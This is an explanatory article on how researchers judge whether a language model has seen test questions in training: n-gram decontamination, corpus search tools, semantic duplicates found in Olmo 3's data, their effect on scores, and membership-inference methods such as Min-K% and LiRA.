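# The limits of knowing what a pretrained language model has seen, and the use of controlled corpora

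## What it means for a model to have seen something

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from a corpus, the text its developers train it on. Researchers usually test a model to find out what it can do, but how to interpret the result depends on what the corpus contained. A correct answer is weaker evidence of ability if the question appeared in training than if it was new. Telling whether a question was new is difficult even with access to the corpus. Some researchers search corpora for test material or examine trained models for traces of it. Others decide what the corpus will contain before training begins.

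### Pretraining and the corpus

Training starts with pretraining. A tokenizer, a small separate program, first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model, at this point a large set of numbers with random values (its parameters), receives a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The training software compares this forecast with the token that really follows and shifts the parameters slightly, so that the true token becomes more likely. The quantity that training reduces is the average surprise over all N tokens:

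$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here p is the probability the model gave to token x at position t, given the tokens before it. Researchers often express the surprise in bits per byte, dividing it by the length of the raw text to compare models with different tokenizers. A higher value means the text is less familiar to the model.

Each text slightly changes the same parameters that every other text changes, and this procedure keeps no separate record of any document. Whether a model has seen a text is therefore a fact about its training history, and nobody can simply look it up in the finished model.

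Pretraining produces a base model, which post-training turns into an assistant or a reasoner. Post-training uses example answers and reinforcement learning, in which software scores the model's attempts and training favours the successful ones. It uses far less text than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining and 45 billion of post-training for Olmo 3 7B, a model with a public corpus. Post-training can still matter for a test. The post-training data of SmolLM3, another open model, include synthetic questions derived from the training portion of GSM8K, a benchmark (a standard test) of school word problems.

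Pretraining corpora now contain trillions of tokens. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company Reflection started with 245 billion web pages and had 97 billion left after removing exact copies. It then filtered these further and added program code and scanned documents, ending with 13.7 trillion distinct tokens. The model trained on parts of this material more than once, for a total of 23.8 trillion training tokens. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence used a corpus of 22 trillion tokens for four of the six models in *K2-Horizon* (2026). These counts are approximate because they depend on the tokenizer. For example, the 12.5 trillion tokens of *Motif 3* (2026) would be more than 15 trillion with the tokenizers of comparable models.

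*The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate that an average college-age person has encountered about 350 million words, with the caution that a model gets only the text, without the rich setting in which people encounter language. The K2 corpus contains about 60,000 times that number of tokens. Counting a token as three-quarters of a word, one person reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need more than 100,000 years to read it.

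Nobody reads a pretraining corpus in full. The K2 Team used automatic classifiers to sort 7.75 billion web documents by quality, topic and format, and its staff looked at random samples. They found this valuable and surprising. Among their 250 million mathematics problems, they expected those with the longest machine-written solutions to be the hardest. Most of those problems instead involved testing whether a large number is prime or finding its prime factors. Reflection had a model score a few thousand documents per subject area and used the scores to choose filters for the rest. Such labels describe a corpus as a whole and cannot show whether it contains a particular problem.

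### Kinds of exposure

A model has been exposed to a text if its training data included that text or something that reveals its content. Suppose a test contains this problem: "A baker packs 96 rolls into boxes of 8 and sells each box for 3 euros. How much money does she take if she sells every box?" The answer is 36 euros. A corpus could have prepared a model for this problem in several ways.

| Kind of exposure | What the corpus might contain |
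|---|---|
| Verbatim copy | The question word for word, with "36 euros" beneath it |
| Near copy | The same text with "buns" for "rolls", or in another layout |
| Translation or paraphrase | The baker's problem in Polish, or retold in fresh sentences |
| Same problem in other words | "A school seats 96 pupils at tables of 8. Each table needs 3 jugs of water. How many jugs?" |
| Text that teaches the method | A lesson on dividing to find the number of groups, then multiplying by the amount per group |
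| Indirect exposure | A study guide by another model that had itself trained on the baker's problem |

Developers mostly look for test material by matching strings. They take n-grams, runs of n consecutive tokens, from each test question and search for them in the corpus. Reflection uses 13-grams and discards any document that contains at least 30% of the distinct 13-grams in a single test item. This catches verbatim copies and many near copies. The K2 Team, which uses 8-grams, states that its search will not find paraphrased or translated items. This problem was already known in 2023. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, published that year, Yang, Chiang and colleagues trained models on reworded test questions and brought them to the level of GPT-4, then a leading model, on three well-known benchmarks, including GSM8K.

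The problem about pupils at their tables is even less like the one about the baker, since the two share a calculation but no sentences. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call such a text a semantic duplicate, meaning that it shares the logical structure of the test item, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. Paraphrases and translations are the closest semantic duplicates. The definition also includes a more general problem that the same procedure solves, so the class is wide and its boundary is hard to draw.

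Training a model on other examples of a task is ordinary teaching. In a paper for *The First Data Contamination Workshop* (2024), Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley call the skill a model gains this way "prior task understanding" and do not count it against a test score. Their experiments show that it may be hard to tell from the score which kind of examples a model has seen. They gave GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, extra pretraining on either the test examples or other examples of the same task, and the other examples often helped as much.

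A model may need very little training material to improve at a type of problem. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) replaced 0.09% of a corpus with synthetic school mathematics problems. The resulting model did much better on problems of that type, and slightly better even on ones that needed more steps than any it had trained on. Someone reading random samples of the corpus could easily miss a share that small.

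Indirect exposure has grown as developers have trained models on text that other models wrote. Models wrote about 10 trillion tokens of the K2 training data. Qwen3 and GPT-OSS solved the mathematics problems, and GPT-OSS then rewrote Qwen3's solutions as study guides (566 billion tokens) and dialogues (1.5 trillion). The developers of Qwen3 and GPT-OSS have not published the corpora they trained those models on. If the baker's problem was in one of them, some form of it may have passed into the K2 data, which anyone can download, and no record would show how it got there.

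*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports that, in web text rephrased by models, at most 0.057% of documents shared a 10-gram with a test item. But rephrasing breaks up such strings, so the audit could have missed reworded test items. When NVIDIA's developers screened the post-training data of *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), they compared meanings as well as strings and had a language model judge the candidates. They removed only about 0.09% of the samples, but these matched 6% of all the questions in 30 benchmarks.

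### When exposure is contamination

Contamination is exposure to test material that makes a model's score overstate the ability the test is meant to measure. Palavalli and her co-authors define it more broadly, as any leak that signals the right answer to at least one test item, whatever its effect on the score. They generally exclude leaks of a question without its answer. Decontamination means removing test material from a corpus before training.

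The narrower definition is useful because exposure does not always raise a score. Bordt and Pawelczyk planted benchmark questions with their answers in the corpus of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Repeating the material four times inflated the model's score by about one percentage point, while repeating it 144 times inflated the score by 19 points. Most of the effect of light exposure had faded by the end of training. The model was small by current standards, so the figures may not carry over to larger models, but they show that having benchmark questions in the corpus does not necessarily make a score worthless.

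A model's ability to recite the baker's problem does not prove that the problem was in its corpus either. In another part of the same training run, Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated an earlier experiment on texts that did not appear verbatim in the corpus, and the model still completed 74.4% of them word for word.

### From a solved problem to an ability

Experiments on what models can do commonly rest on a short inference:

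1. The model solved the task.
2. Neither the answer nor anything that gives it away was available in training.
3. So the model can generalise, that is, do something that its training texts did not already do for it.

Anyone can check the first premise by marking the answers. Without the premise about training, recall would explain the model's success just as well. That premise is much harder to support, because it says the content appears nowhere in the corpus in any form. A single copy refutes it, but a search that finds nothing shows only that no document met that search's criteria for a match.

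How much the inference proves also depends on what "available" means. If the corpus held no copy of the baker's problem, the model did more than reproduce a memorized answer. If it held no semantic duplicate either, the model applied a method to a new case. To conclude that the model worked out the method itself, one would have to rule out every lesson on division and multiplication, and an ordinary web corpus is bound to contain some. Many disputes about whether a model "really" reasons arise because people mean different things by "available". The premise is safest when no answer existed anywhere at the time of training, though even then the corpus may have contained most of the method.

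Anna Rogers, a computational linguist at the IT University of Copenhagen, argued in a 2024 workshop keynote that if "emergent properties" of language models means generalisation beyond the training data, researchers had not established that any exist and lacked the method for doing so. Models may still generalise widely, even if no one has shown it in this way. The same difficulty affects research on training methods. *LittleLearner* (Li, Zeller and colleagues, 2026) points out that when earlier exposure is unknown, an improvement after post-training could be a new ability or an old one that post-training brought out.

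### Who is looking

How much an investigator can say about a model's exposure depends on the data and records they have. A developer has the whole corpus and can keep records while building it. Reflection fixed its training sequences before the first training step and linked every span of tokens to its source document. The K2 Team compared all its data with 208 benchmarks, then removed matches for the 18 on which it reports results. For GSM8K, this meant removing 5,218 matches in 966 documents. This is reasonable for the team's own scores, but it gives no assurance to anyone who tests the models on the other 190 benchmarks.

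When a corpus is open, an outsider can run that missing search, or a better one, and has no stake in the outcome. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a corpus of pre-1918 Polish, notes that outside auditors of published corpora "keep finding what the builders did not report". Searching by meaning takes far more computation than matching strings, which limits how much text an audit can cover. Spiesberger and colleagues covered 1% of the pretraining text of Olmo 3.

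Most outsiders have access only to a model's outputs. They can use these to judge whether a given text was in its training data, which is called membership inference. CoDeC, a related method from *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025), tests for whole datasets. It gives scores near 100% for datasets that were in the corpus, but some that were never there still reach 60% because the corpus held similar material. An investigator who gets a middling score therefore can't be sure whether the model saw the dataset itself or only similar material.

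### Fixing the corpus beforehand

All three investigators start from a finished corpus or a finished model and work backwards. The alternative is a controlled corpus, whose contents researchers set or alter for an experiment. They may add or remove one kind of text and leave the rest unchanged, as Bordt and Pawelczyk did, or they may build a restricted corpus, whose texts all meet one criterion, such as a latest date or a school level.

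A model trained on a restricted corpus may fail a test because it is too small or was trained too briefly, not because of the text its developers withheld. Researchers therefore train a twin model with the same design and amount of computation on an unrestricted corpus. Li and colleagues, who restricted their model to primary-school material, trained its twin on unfiltered text from the same web collection. If the twin passes a test that the restricted model fails, the missing text is the likely cause.

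With a controlled corpus, experimenters try to exclude material from the start instead of checking later whether it was absent. Their filters still make mistakes, and the corpus is smaller. The primary-school corpus has 88 billion tokens, 1/250 as many as the K2 corpus. The value of the approach therefore depends on how much an experimenter gains by fixing exposure beforehand if nobody can establish it afterwards.

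## Searching an open corpus for test questions: Olmo 3

Investigators have the best chance of finding out after training what a model has seen if they have the whole corpus. They have it for Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 along with its pretraining text and post-training data. Spiesberger and colleagues searched this material for questions from four benchmarks, matching by meaning as well as by wording. The more common method matches by wording alone, as OpenAI did for GPT-3 in 2020.

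### The 13-word check

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained largely on web pages. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes how the model's developers tried to keep test questions out of the corpus. They lowercased all text, removed punctuation and searched for 13-word sequences that appeared in both a benchmark and the corpus. They deleted each match along with 200 characters around it, and removed any document that these cuts split into more than ten pieces.

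At first they had deleted a whole document after a single match. This removed too many books, because a test based on Wikipedia may include an article that quotes one line of a book. They also ignored any run that occurred in more than ten documents, since most such runs were stock phrases or legal boilerplate.

A bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books. The developers discovered this only when they analysed the remaining overlaps. Retraining the model would have cost too much, so they estimated the effect on benchmark scores instead. For each benchmark they picked out the "clean" questions, which shared no long run of words with the corpus (8 to 13 words for most benchmarks), and compared the score on these with the overall score. A lower clean score would suggest that contamination had inflated the result. In a quarter of the benchmarks the check flagged more than half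 of the questions, but most scores hardly changed.

The developers then read some of the matches. The check had flagged 94% of the questions in DROP, a reading test, but the corpus contained only the test's passages, not its questions or answers, and the model receives the passages during the test anyway. In the Winograd test, which asks what a pronoun refers to, they found 132 of the puzzles in the corpus in a different format, and the clean score was 2.6% lower. They also withheld results for several language-modelling tests because the corpus contained almost all of the test text.

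PIQA, a test of physical common sense, was harder to interpret. The score on clean questions was three percentage points lower, but a model one twenty-fifth the size, with far less capacity to memorize, showed a similar drop. The developers therefore suspected that the flagged questions were easier, but could not prove it. The whole comparison has this weakness, since clean questions may differ from the rest in difficulty. There may also be very few of them. In QuAC, another reading test, only 38 of 7,353 questions were clean.

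A year later, *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on DeepMind's model Gopher, raised a different objection, that GPT-3's results in question answering, translation and even simple arithmetic could draw on memorized text in ways an n-gram filter would not easily detect.

Researchers working with a small model can now afford the retraining that OpenAI could not. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) deleted every row of a corpus that shared a 13-gram with a benchmark, 0.13% of 630 million rows, and trained a 1.34-billion-parameter model from scratch. It concludes that this model cannot have memorized the test items. The check does not establish this, because a reworded item with its answer would have survived the deletion. *FLUX* (2026) likewise describes its training data as free of contamination after an n-gram screen flagged 243 of about 62 million documents.

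Such counts are also hard to compare. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that the GPT-3 audit and a later study of the web corpus C4 used n-grams of different lengths and cleaned the text differently. In the model releases that Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed, n-gram lengths ranged from 10 to 20. Only the report on Google's Gemini 2.5 mentioned a search by meaning, and it did not describe the method.

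### Finding any string in a corpus

OpenAI ran a single check of one corpus against a fixed list of benchmarks. Later tools let outsiders search published corpora for any text they choose. For *What's In My Big Data?* (2024), Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues used an existing search engine that lists the documents containing each word. They looked for 82 test datasets in four corpora and counted an example as present if a single document contained all its input fields, such as both sentences of a pair. They report that 67 of the datasets did not appear, but that one corpus, RedPajama, contained every example of COPA, a test of cause and effect.

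*Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data* (Liu, 2025) describes infini-gram, a faster tool for finding strings of any length. It uses a suffix array, which is a list of all positions in a corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. In the six-word corpus "the cat saw the cat sit", the text from position 2 ("cat saw the…") comes first, followed by the text from position 5 ("cat sit"), and the full order is 2, 5, 3, 6, 1, 4. Sorting puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so the two occurrences of "the cat", at positions 1 and 4, are the last two entries.

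To count a phrase, the software only has to find the first and last entries that begin with it. It repeatedly halves the list to find them, which takes about 40 steps for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. Liu indexed 5 trillion tokens this way, and a count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

A compressed version, infini-gram mini, needs less than half as much space as the text itself. Liu and his co-workers used it to index 83 terabytes of text and to check 24 benchmarks. They cut each test question into overlapping strings of 50 characters, one starting at each word, and calculated the share of these strings that occurred anywhere in the corpus:

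$$\eta = \frac{\text{number of strings found at least once}}{\text{number of strings in the question}}$$

They called a question "dirty" if η was at least 80%, "suspicious" if it was at least 20% but below 80%, and "clean" if it was below 20%. Twelve of the 24 benchmarks had more than trivial contamination, and most of the questions they found in the corpora appeared next to the correct answer.

A match of this kind is strong evidence of exposure, because anyone can read the matching document. But a small change in wording can make a copy harder to detect. The baker's problem from the previous section contains 17 such strings. If the corpus has a copy that says "buns" instead of "rolls", five of them no longer match, η falls to 71%, and the question's label changes from dirty to suspicious.

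*BenchMarker* (2026) reports that, on multiple-choice questions, exact matching with infini-gram identified contamination significantly less accurately than a web search whose results a language model judged. The web search also finds reworded questions, but it does not show whether a particular corpus contains them.

### Searching by meaning

Spiesberger and colleagues searched the Olmo 3 data themselves for semantic duplicates. They chose four benchmarks:

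- MBPP, short Python exercises for beginners.
- CodeForces, problems from programming contests, usually with a story around them.
- MuSR, of which they used the murder mysteries, long stories with two suspects.
- ZebraLogic, logic puzzles in which the solver fills a grid from a list of clues.

They took a random 1% of the pretraining text and all of the post-training data, about 260 gigabytes in total. An embedding model converted every passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. Such models learn to give passages with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity of two passages with vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

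$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

This took two days on eight H100 processors. At that rate, the complete corpus would take more than six months on the same processors.

High similarity does not make two texts duplicates, since they may only share a topic. For each MBPP and CodeForces problem, the researchers therefore took 100 candidates from each of the five datasets searched, all from the 0.1% of passages most similar to the problem. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged whether each candidate duplicated the problem, and the stronger Gemini 3 Pro rechecked the pairs it marked as duplicates. Almost none of the least similar candidates were duplicates, but 60–85% of those with a similarity above 0.8 were.

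One of the pairs shows what the judge accepted:

| | Problem |
|---|---|
| MBPP test item | Given a string of 0s and 1s, find the stretch in which the 0s outnumber the 1s by the most, and return the difference |
| Olmo 3 post-training data | Given a list of whole numbers, some perhaps negative, find the unbroken stretch with the largest sum, and return the sum |

Replacing every 0 with +1 and every 1 with −1 turns the test item into the training problem. For the string 11000010001, the answer is 6, from a stretch of seven 0s and one 1. Both problems can be solved by keeping a running total, restarting when it drops below zero, and recording the highest value reached. No string search would connect the two texts. But the training text does not mention the replacement, so a model that had learned from it would still have to supply that step.

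Other pairs are much closer. One test item asks for a Python function that computes the volume of a sphere, and the search found a one-line C function for the same purpose. The C version is wrong because C rounds 4/3 down to 1 when both numbers are integers. A duplicate can therefore show a model the task without giving it a correct answer.

Every MBPP problem and 75.9% of the CodeForces problems had at least one semantic duplicate among their candidates. Easier contest problems were more likely to have one. The most similar passage was a duplicate for only 28.4% of the CodeForces problems, so a search that checked only that passage would have missed many duplicates. The researchers found no duplicates for MuSR in either the post-training data or the pretraining sample.

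They then ran the filters that developers use on the confirmed pairs:

| Filter | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| 50-character match, as for GPT-4 | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| 13-word overlap, as for GPT-3 | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's own procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All filters tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The comparison somewhat understates how well the filters work, because the Olmo team had already screened its data for matching strings, which left mostly pairs that such a screen misses. The kinds of duplicate explain the low figures better. Of the CodeForces pairs, 63.2% shared a method but posed different problems, and only 15.3% were close to verbatim.

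The search also found at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set word for word in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data. Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage of training. Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused the rise, though reinforcement learning may also have improved the model's reasoning in general. The previous stage had raised the score by more than ten points, and they found no copies in its data. The Olmo team has since corrected the error. Ordinary string matching can find verbatim copies without embeddings, but these were still in the training data, so having a suitable method does not guarantee that a corpus is clean.

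### How reliable the counts are

Spiesberger and colleagues checked the judge by labelling 190 pairs by hand. The judge accepted at least 96% of the pairs that posed the same problem. It was worse at recognizing training problems that were more general than the test item, missing 30.4% of these for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates. The researchers call their figures lower bounds because the judge missed more than it wrongly accepted and they checked only the selected candidates.

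That is plausible for the total number of duplicates. It is less certain for the share of test problems with at least one, because a single false match among hundreds of candidates is enough for a problem to count. In the hand-labelled MBPP sample, the judge accepted 4.5% of unrelated pairs. If it made such errors independently, a problem with no duplicates at all would still get at least one false match among 100 candidates with probability

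$$1 - 0.955^{100} \approx 0.99$$

The second check by Gemini 3 Pro should remove many of these errors. The MBPP result also has more support than a single match would give, because about 40% of all MBPP candidates were duplicates, far more than the error rate could produce. CodeForces problems typically had only a few duplicates each. In the hand-labelled sample, the judge accepted no unrelated CodeForces pairs but accepted 4.3% of the CodeForces pairs in which the training problem was simpler than the test problem. The true share for CodeForces could therefore be higher or lower than 76%.

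The instructions for the second check were also looser than the definition of a semantic duplicate. A text could pass if it gave significant insight into a major part of the test problem, even if it was not enough to solve the whole problem. Some of the CodeForces "duplicates" may therefore be texts that help with the test question rather than versions of it.

### Duplicates in other languages

Translations made up 1.6% of the confirmed pairs for CodeForces and 1.0% for MBPP. In one such pair, the test task is to sort a dictionary by value, and the training text is a few lines of Python under a Chinese comment describing the same task.

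The share could grow as developers use machine translation to fill gaps in smaller languages. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes a pretraining corpus translated into 36 languages. If an English source document contains a test question, its translations will too, but a search for the English wording will not find the translated versions. Yao and colleagues (2024), whom the paper cites, reported that translated test items can still raise scores. The MultiSynt team therefore screened the English documents before translating them. This removes verbatim copies, but a test item already reworded in the English source passes the screen and enters the corpus in dozens of languages.

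### What duplicates do to a score

Finding duplicates does not show that they helped the model, so Spiesberger and colleagues tested their effect by fine-tuning Olmo 3 (training the finished model further on a small set of examples). They split each of three benchmarks in half and trained the model on copies or duplicates of one half, with worked solutions by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested it on the original questions from both halves. If the model had merely memorized answers, its score would rise only on the "seen" half.

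The researchers created the duplicates for this purpose. Each MuSR mystery comes from a diagram of facts and clues, so they could generate a new story from the same diagram, or from one with different facts about the innocent suspect. For MBPP, they had a model write alternative solutions, and for ZebraLogic, they reworded the puzzles.

For each benchmark, they also chose a control, a different test of a similar ability. They call a gain "shallow" if it extends to unseen questions from the same benchmark but not to the control.

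| Benchmark | Training examples | Before | Seen half | Unseen half | Control, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Verbatim copies | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3%, 27.7% |
| MuSR | Semantic duplicates | 66.0% | 87.5% | 87.9% | 28.3%, 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic | Verbatim copies | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1%, 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic | Paraphrases | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | 50.1%, 49.3% |
| MBPP | Verbatim copies | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3%, 49.2% |
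| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3%, 67.0% |

The score rose by more than 20 points on both halves of MuSR, and duplicates worked as well as verbatim copies. Training on the corpus passages most similar to MuSR, which were not duplicates, changed the score by less than three points, so a shared topic was not enough to explain the gain. Some of the gain probably came from the worked solutions. In a shorter run, training on verbatim copies brought the model to 87.1% with solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, but only to 82.5% with solutions by the weaker GPT-4.1 mini.

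The other benchmarks fit the pattern less well. Paraphrased ZebraLogic puzzles hardly helped, and puzzles that were also reordered and moved to a new subject lowered the score by more than eight points. Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of the ZebraLogic test set, so the "unseen" half was not really unseen. On MBPP, duplicates raised the score on the unseen half by 7.2 points, with a standard error of about 3.4 points on each score. They raised the score on the control, a programming test called HumanEval, by even more, so the gain was not shallow by the researchers' own criterion.

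The case for shallow gains therefore depends mainly on MuSR, and its control is weak. That control, TrueDetective, is a set of difficult detective stories on which Olmo 3 scored 28% before the extra training, when guessing would score about 24%. A model could become noticeably better at reasoning about crimes and still have to guess on nearly all of these stories. The ZebraLogic control consists of science questions, which have little to do with logic grids. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge both problems and recommend controls on which the model starts well above chance.

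### How large a dose is realistic

The first experiments trained the model on nothing but duplicates, which no developer would do. The researchers therefore estimated how common duplicates are in real training data. Of the 0.1% of passages most similar to an MBPP problem, about 40% were duplicates of it:

$$0.001 \times 0.40 = 0.0004 = \frac{4}{10{,}000}$$

They then fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 ordinary post-training examples. In a second run, they replaced 500 of these with MuSR duplicates, four for each of 125 problems. They chose MuSR because Olmo 3's data seemed to contain no duplicates of it, so the first run could serve as a clean comparison. After ten passes through the data, the models trained with duplicates outscored the clean ones on the unseen half of MuSR by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3-8B and 11.4 for Qwen3.5-9B.

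All three differences were statistically significant, but the result for Olmo 3 is fragile. Its two runs were level on the unseen half after five passes, and part of the later gap arose because the clean model's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. The Qwen models are better evidence because they had gained from the duplicates by the fifth pass.

The estimated rate is even less certain. Four in 10,000 is the rate for a single test problem, and the MBPP test set has 257 problems. Unless many passages duplicate several problems at once, about a tenth of all the training text would have to be MBPP duplicates, which is hard to believe of a corpus taken mostly from the web. An appendix to the paper gives a very different figure, tens to a hundred duplicates for each MBPP problem among some 350 million texts. If that covers all the texts and not just the candidates given to the judge, the true rate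 is more than a thousand times lower. A safer description of the experiment is that duplicates of MuSR made up 5% of the fine-tuning data and the models went through them ten times.

Fine-tuning is a reasonable stand-in for post-training, where many of the duplicates were. It is a poorer one for pretraining, where a duplicate lies among trillions of other tokens and its effect may fade as training continues, as it did in Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiment. None of these tests shows how much the duplicates raised Olmo 3's published MBPP score. Measuring that would require removing the duplicates and retraining the model.

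### Practice or contamination

Even if the gains are real, it may be wrong to call them contamination. Palavalli and her co-authors, for example, do not count training on other examples of a task against a score. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, also treat such training as a separate issue. They do not regard it as malpractice, but they show that it distorts comparisons, because one model may beat another only because it had more of this training. They propose fine-tuning all the models on the same task data before comparing them.

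Li and Flanigan's *Task Contamination* is stricter because it examines the claim that a score is "few-shot". Developers often use this term to mean that the model saw only a few examples of the task, all of them in the test prompt, which is wrong if training included many more. The paper found that models did better on test datasets released before their training data were collected than on those released after. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the GPT-3 paper, had already left open whether the examples in a prompt taught the model a new task or helped it recognize one from training, and said that the answer probably varied from task to task.

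Developers who search by meaning have to decide how similar an example must be to count as a match. For *IronLLM* (2026), a family of small models, the developers searched their fine-tuning data with embeddings but counted an example only if it matched a test item in both its meaning and what it asked for. They did not count related examples that someone had written independently. Under that rule, many of the CodeForces pairs with the same method but a different problem would probably not count, and the share of affected test problems could be far below 76%.

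The right rule depends on what the score is supposed to show. Training on thousands of short Python functions is a legitimate way to get good at writing them, but it makes MBPP scores poor evidence that a model can work out methods for itself. Spiesberger and colleagues accept that developers may reasonably try to cover every common task in training, and that models could be useful even if most of their generalization were shallow. They ask developers who do this to say so, because people reading benchmark scores usually assume that the training and test material are separate.

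## Asking the model what it has seen: audits without the data

Anyone can download and search the Olmo 3 training data, but most developers of leading models keep their corpora secret. The law now requires them to publish some information about the contents. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market must publish a summary of its training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. This rule has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for older ones. For text collected from the web, they must list the domain names that supplied the most content, generally the top 10%. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to describe their datasets in broad terms, including where the data came from and whether they used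 synthetic data. They may give the number of data points as a range.

A summary like this cannot show whether a model saw a particular text. Suppose a teacher posted the baker's problem on a school forum. If the forum is small, its domain name will not be on the list. Even if it is listed, a reader does not know whether the crawler fetched that page, whether a filter later dropped it, or whether another site had copied the problem. To find out, an outsider has to look for traces of the text in the model's behaviour.

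### From surprise to Min-K%

Most membership inference methods use the probabilities that a model assigns to the tokens of a text, which requires what researchers call gray-box access. With black-box access, an investigator sees only the text the model generates.

The simplest method is to measure the model's average prediction error on a text, the same quantity that training reduces. If the error is low, the investigator guesses that the text was in the corpus. But some texts, such as a list of the months or a standard legal notice, are easy to predict from general knowledge of the language, so the error will be low even if they were not in the corpus.

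Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed looking only at the most surprising tokens. They reasoned that an unseen text usually contains a few words that the model did not expect, and that a text from the corpus contains fewer of them. Their score, Min-K% Prob, averages the log probability of the k% least likely tokens, here called the set E:

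$$\text{Min-K\%}(x) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{i \in E}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Suppose two texts have ten tokens each. The model gives every token in the first a probability of 0.37. In the second, it gives eight tokens a probability of 0.9 and two a probability of 0.01. The average surprise is about 1.0 for both, so the simple method cannot distinguish them. With k = 20, the value Shi and colleagues settled on, Min-K% uses only the two least likely tokens in each text. The first text scores −1.0 and the second −4.6, so an investigator would guess that the model had seen the first.

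WikiMIA, a benchmark built to test the Min-K% method, consists of Wikipedia articles about events. It has 394 old articles, which the models had probably trained on, and 394 created after the start of 2023, which they could not have seen. Results of such tests are usually reported as an AUC, the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen seen text as more familiar than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. Over five models, Min-K% reached an average of 0.72, against 0.67 for average surprise. Larger models and longer texts made detection easier.

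Later detectors have improved on this only slightly. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (Ke, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also accounts for how uncertain the model was at each position, because a correct prediction means less where only one continuation was plausible. Its detector averaged 0.70 on WikiMIA, compared with 0.68 for Min-K%, and 0.63 on a similar benchmark of posts from the question site Stack Exchange, compared with 0.59. With a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of the unseen texts, the new detector found 22% of the seen Wikipedia texts and 14% of the seen posts.

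### Why one text leaves so little trace

Even these modest results may overstate how well the methods work. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested the existing methods on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. All the models were trained on the Pile, a public corpus, so the researchers knew which texts were in the training data. In most settings the methods barely beat guessing.

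One of their two reasons is that the pretraining corpus is huge and the model trains on each text only once or a few times, so a single text leaves little trace.

Stronger attacks help only to a limited extent. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes and Shumailov, 2025) tested LiRA, one of the strongest known. LiRA trains many reference models, some with the text in question and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles. The paper trained its reference models on more than 20 billion tokens and attacked models of up to a billion parameters. LiRA did better than chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. An outsider could hardly use it on a closed model, because the reference models need training data similar to the target's.

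The other reason is that the line between seen and unseen texts is fuzzy. If the corpus contains the baker's problem with "buns" in place of "rolls", the original is labeled unseen, even though the model was trained on nearly every word of it. A detector that flags the original is scored as wrong for detecting a real exposure.

The same difficulty helps explain how a model can recite a text that did not appear word for word in its corpus, as in Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiment. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Ken Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) removed the training texts that a model had completed verbatim and retrained the model from scratch. The new model still completed some of them. Near-copies of some of these texts had stayed in the corpus, while for others only short overlapping passages had. A long and unusual completion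 is still good evidence that the content appeared somewhere in the model's training data.

### Comparison texts that give the answer away

Another weakness of WikiMIA is that its seen and unseen texts come from different years. An article about an event in 2023 mentions people, places and products that older articles do not. A detector could separate the two groups by these differences without measuring whether the model had trained on the texts.

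In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2025) trained classifiers that used only the texts and never queried the model. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) report in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* that these "blind" classifiers did as well as membership inference or better. A high AUC on a membership inference benchmark may therefore reflect the texts rather than the model.

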